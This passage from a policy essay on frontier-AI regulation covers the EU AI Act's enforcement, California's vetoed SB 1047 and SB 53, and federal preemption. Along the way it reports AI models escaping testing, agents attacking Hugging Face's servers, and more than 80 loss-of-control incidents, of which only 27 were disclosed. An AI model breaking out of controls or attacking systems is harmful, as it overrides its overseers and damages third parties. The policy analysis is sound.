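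Parts of the Act support the Commission. Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can begin before a model is finished. The exemption for testing also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-out fits that definition poorly.

Scannell's argument about an unreleased model fits the Act's wording better. The Act's test is whether a company has supplied a model to the market, and a model that breaks into someone's servers may affect the market without anyone having supplied it. The virus comparison shows why a regulator would want this power, but not that lawmakers granted it. The Commission has a stronger case for asking how OpenAI and Anthropic manage risks in general, because both have other models on sale in the EU. Its requests for information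 could therefore be lawful even if a fine for the escape would not be. No EU court has ruled on the question.

The available remedies may not suit these cases anyway. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but such an order has no effect on a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another. Pandit suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic are following the code they signed, and spelling out what they might have to do, such as cutting off a model's internet access until they have fixed a safety problem.

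### The cost of the Act, and its first retreat

Critics have said since 2023 that the Act would slow European AI. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models, by two years. Defenders of the Act, including the Commission, usually reply that most large providers signed the code.

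The signatures show that these companies expect to be able to live with the rules, but not that the rules are easy to comply with, since the duties apply whether or not a company signs and signing brings lighter scrutiny. Mistral signed the code weeks after asking for a delay, and Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. But the heaviest duties apply only to models that are expensive to train, and many of those models' developers already ran safety tests under voluntary commitments. For them, the rules mostly add the work of documenting what they do and dealing with the regulator.

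Europe's experience gives limited support to the British fear that a law would lead developers to withhold their models. The major American developers signed up to the EU's rules and answered to the AI Office when their tests went wrong. But American companies have sometimes withheld products. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-handling models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The AI Act was probably not the main cause, because Meta's main dispute at the time was over data protection law and the use of people's posts for training.

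The complaint about burdens had more effect on the high-risk rules. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, and the Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

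So a statute can also be loosened, and this one was loosened before some of its main provisions had applied. But changing it took about seven months and needed the agreement of both the Parliament and the national governments, whereas Trump revoked Biden's order in a day. The amending law also tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule.

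## California: the veto of SB 1047 and the law that followed

California's legislature also chose binding law, but the governor vetoed it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. Most leading American AI developers are based in California or do business there, so the bill would have applied to nearly all of them.

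### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for computing. A company that adapted someone else's covered model had the same duties if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency would have reset the compute thresholds every year from 2027, while the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

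The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

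Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. No official had to approve the model, so the developer would make this judgment and might later have to defend it in court.

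The bill had stronger checks than the White House or Seoul commitments. From 2026, developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted report. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Employees and contractors could take concerns to the state without retaliation. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance, and its members could have no financial interest in the companies.

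The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order a company to comply. A court could fine a developer for unsafe practices only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $150 million of computing, the limits were $15 million for the first violation and $45 million for later ones.

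In August 2024, Wiener accepted amendments that weakened the bill. They dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and criminal penalties for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had done so. The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm or imminent threat.

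### Who should decide

Wiener argued that elected legislators should set safety duties before a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, agreed. Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Wiener's office included in its press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted the federal government to set the rules. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that risks to national security were a federal matter and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted, and that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving because it applied to anyone doing business in the state. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according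 to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California took the unusual step of asking the governor to veto SB 1047. They argued that the science of testing models was still immature and that the bill relied on guidance NIST had not yet written. They also thought it focused on extreme scenarios and neglected existing harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination. The objection about guidance was reasonable, but Congress, where they preferred the issue to be decided, had no bill close to passing.

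Other critics worried about the bill's effect on models with downloadable weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in an August 2024 article that developers would stop releasing such models if they had to be able to shut them down and might be liable for what others did with them. She added that university researchers, who cannot afford to train large models, would then lose the models they rely on most.

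The final text addressed part of this objection, because the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. But developers would also have had to test for what might happen if someone removed a model's safeguards. Safeguards are easy to remove from downloadable weights, and the developer cannot reverse the removal, so a company with a dangerous enough model could not have released it openly. Supporters saw preventing such releases as a purpose of the bill.

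Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In July it said it would support the bill if Wiener amended it so that companies designed their own safety plans and faced liability mainly when a poor plan led to a catastrophe. Wiener made many, but not all, of the changes it requested. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

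### The veto message

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, which he considered poor measures of danger. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law ignoring them could give the public a false sense of security.

This is a fair criticism of any compute threshold, but it supports covering more models. Newsom did not propose a lower threshold or a capability test, and he worried in the same passage about curtailing innovation. Covering smaller models would have put the law's costs on smaller companies, which the $100 million condition was meant to spare.

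He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument against the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The argument works well for a tool that screens job applicants, but less well for the harms in SB 1047, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant. The bill also placed its duties on whoever trained the model, so a shop using that model to answer customers would have had no duties under it.

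Finally, Newsom argued that rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are changing. He pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to risk studies he had ordered from state agencies. The bill already required developers to consider the institute's guidance, but it would have set many duties in law before that guidance was complete. Relying on a federal body was also risky, and within nine months of the veto the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its priorities.

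Newsom vetoed the bill without defending voluntary commitments. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He also rejected OpenAI's position on who should regulate AI, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

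Wiener replied that the veto message was contradictory, since it faulted the bill for both going too far and not going far enough. He complained that the governor's office had not raised these points in time to change the text. He said the veto left companies with voluntary commitments, which "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The reporting duties in Biden's order were the main exception at the time.

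### Testing the threshold objection

Whether a model is covered depends heavily on where lawmakers set the threshold. A hypothetical model trained with 3×10^25 operations for $60 million would be at three times the EU's threshold, so the AI Act would presume that it poses a systemic risk. The same model would fall below the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110 and meet neither of SB 1047's conditions. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $150 million would be covered by all three.

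The first model could still be more dangerous if its developer had better methods or data. Efficiency also affects SB 1047's cost condition. If the larger model had cost $90 million, the EU and the executive order would still have covered it, but SB 1047 would not have. Computing tends to get cheaper, so over time the bill would have missed models more powerful than those it was written for.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss highly capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June.

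This supports Newsom's claim that size is a poor measure of danger. SB 1047 would have missed most of one leading developer's new models little more than two years after the veto. The bill's yearly updates might not have helped, because the agency could have lowered the compute threshold starting in 2027 but not the $100 million minimum. At the second model's price, 10^26 operations cost $75 million, so a model trained with less compute than that would still have fallen below the minimum.

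But the disclosure does not show that the veto was right. Newsom had warned about small, specialized models, and these are general-purpose models that Anthropic trained efficiently. The figures also come from a single company, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered those models if they cost enough to train, and the veto left them under no state safety law until 2026. Anthropic itself proposes lowering the threshold.

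### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Li, who had opposed the bill, led it with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. It advised against relying on compute alone to decide which companies to regulate, and did not endorse a particular bill.

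Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he drew on the report to add disclosure duties for the largest developers, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

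SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Newsom had criticized, and sets no minimum training cost. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which protects small companies more directly than SB 1047 did. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

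| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a legal duty of reasonable care | Required; the developer sets the content and must follow it |
| Unreasonably risky release | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
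| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 (last row), but mostly too late to prevent the harm. Under SB 53, the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, missing a report or making a false statement about catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

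Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the bill had lost provisions on safety and liability. Late amendments also narrowed its whistleblower protections, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The protections now mainly cover employees whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an engineer who finds a problem by chance may have to rely on weaker general laws.

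Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while letting public bodies check their claims. The report concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

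In effect, SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises enforceable. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, nobody could penalize Google over its late model card. But if a company promises little, the state has little to enforce, and it has no power to demand a better plan.

### The law's first year

OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in the law. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the law's reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

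SB 1047's wording would have suited the Hugging Face incident better. The bill would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or when important controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone was injured. But the duty would have applied only to models above both of the bill's thresholds. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold for leaving the incident outside regulation. If that is correct, SB 1047 would not have covered it either, though Anthropic does not know how much compute its rivals use.

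In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Three weeks later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in a complaint that OpenAI may have broken the existing law by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). SB 53 allows the attorney general to punish companies that break such commitments.

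The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack on 16 November 2026, but relied on older laws. He alleges that the company violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days. He also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 to the public.

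Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change how OpenAI works. A company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, misleading statements about safety could cost a company far more under general consumer law than under the statute written for frontier models.

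### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called preemption. Developers and their allies in Washington have sought preemption since 2025. They argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Opponents reply that Congress has no rules to replace the state laws, so preemption would leave many risks unregulated.

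In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators tried to make it a condition for receiving federal money, but Republican governors and state attorneys general objected along with Democrats. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That autumn Republican leaders tried again and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill.

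Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI rules except in some areas, such as child safety.

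The order did not cancel SB 53 or any other state law. A federal statute or a regulation authorized by Congress can override state law, but an executive order alone cannot. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with existing federal law or violates the Constitution. It is likely to argue that California is burdening interstate trade. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 may be more vulnerable on free-speech grounds, because it compels companies to publish statements about their products. The threat to broadband money is also limited, because agencies can impose only conditions that Congress has allowed.

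New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Their similarity to California's law weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for frontier safety, because a company can reuse much of its compliance work in all three states. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a law on frontier models nor a general override of state AI laws.
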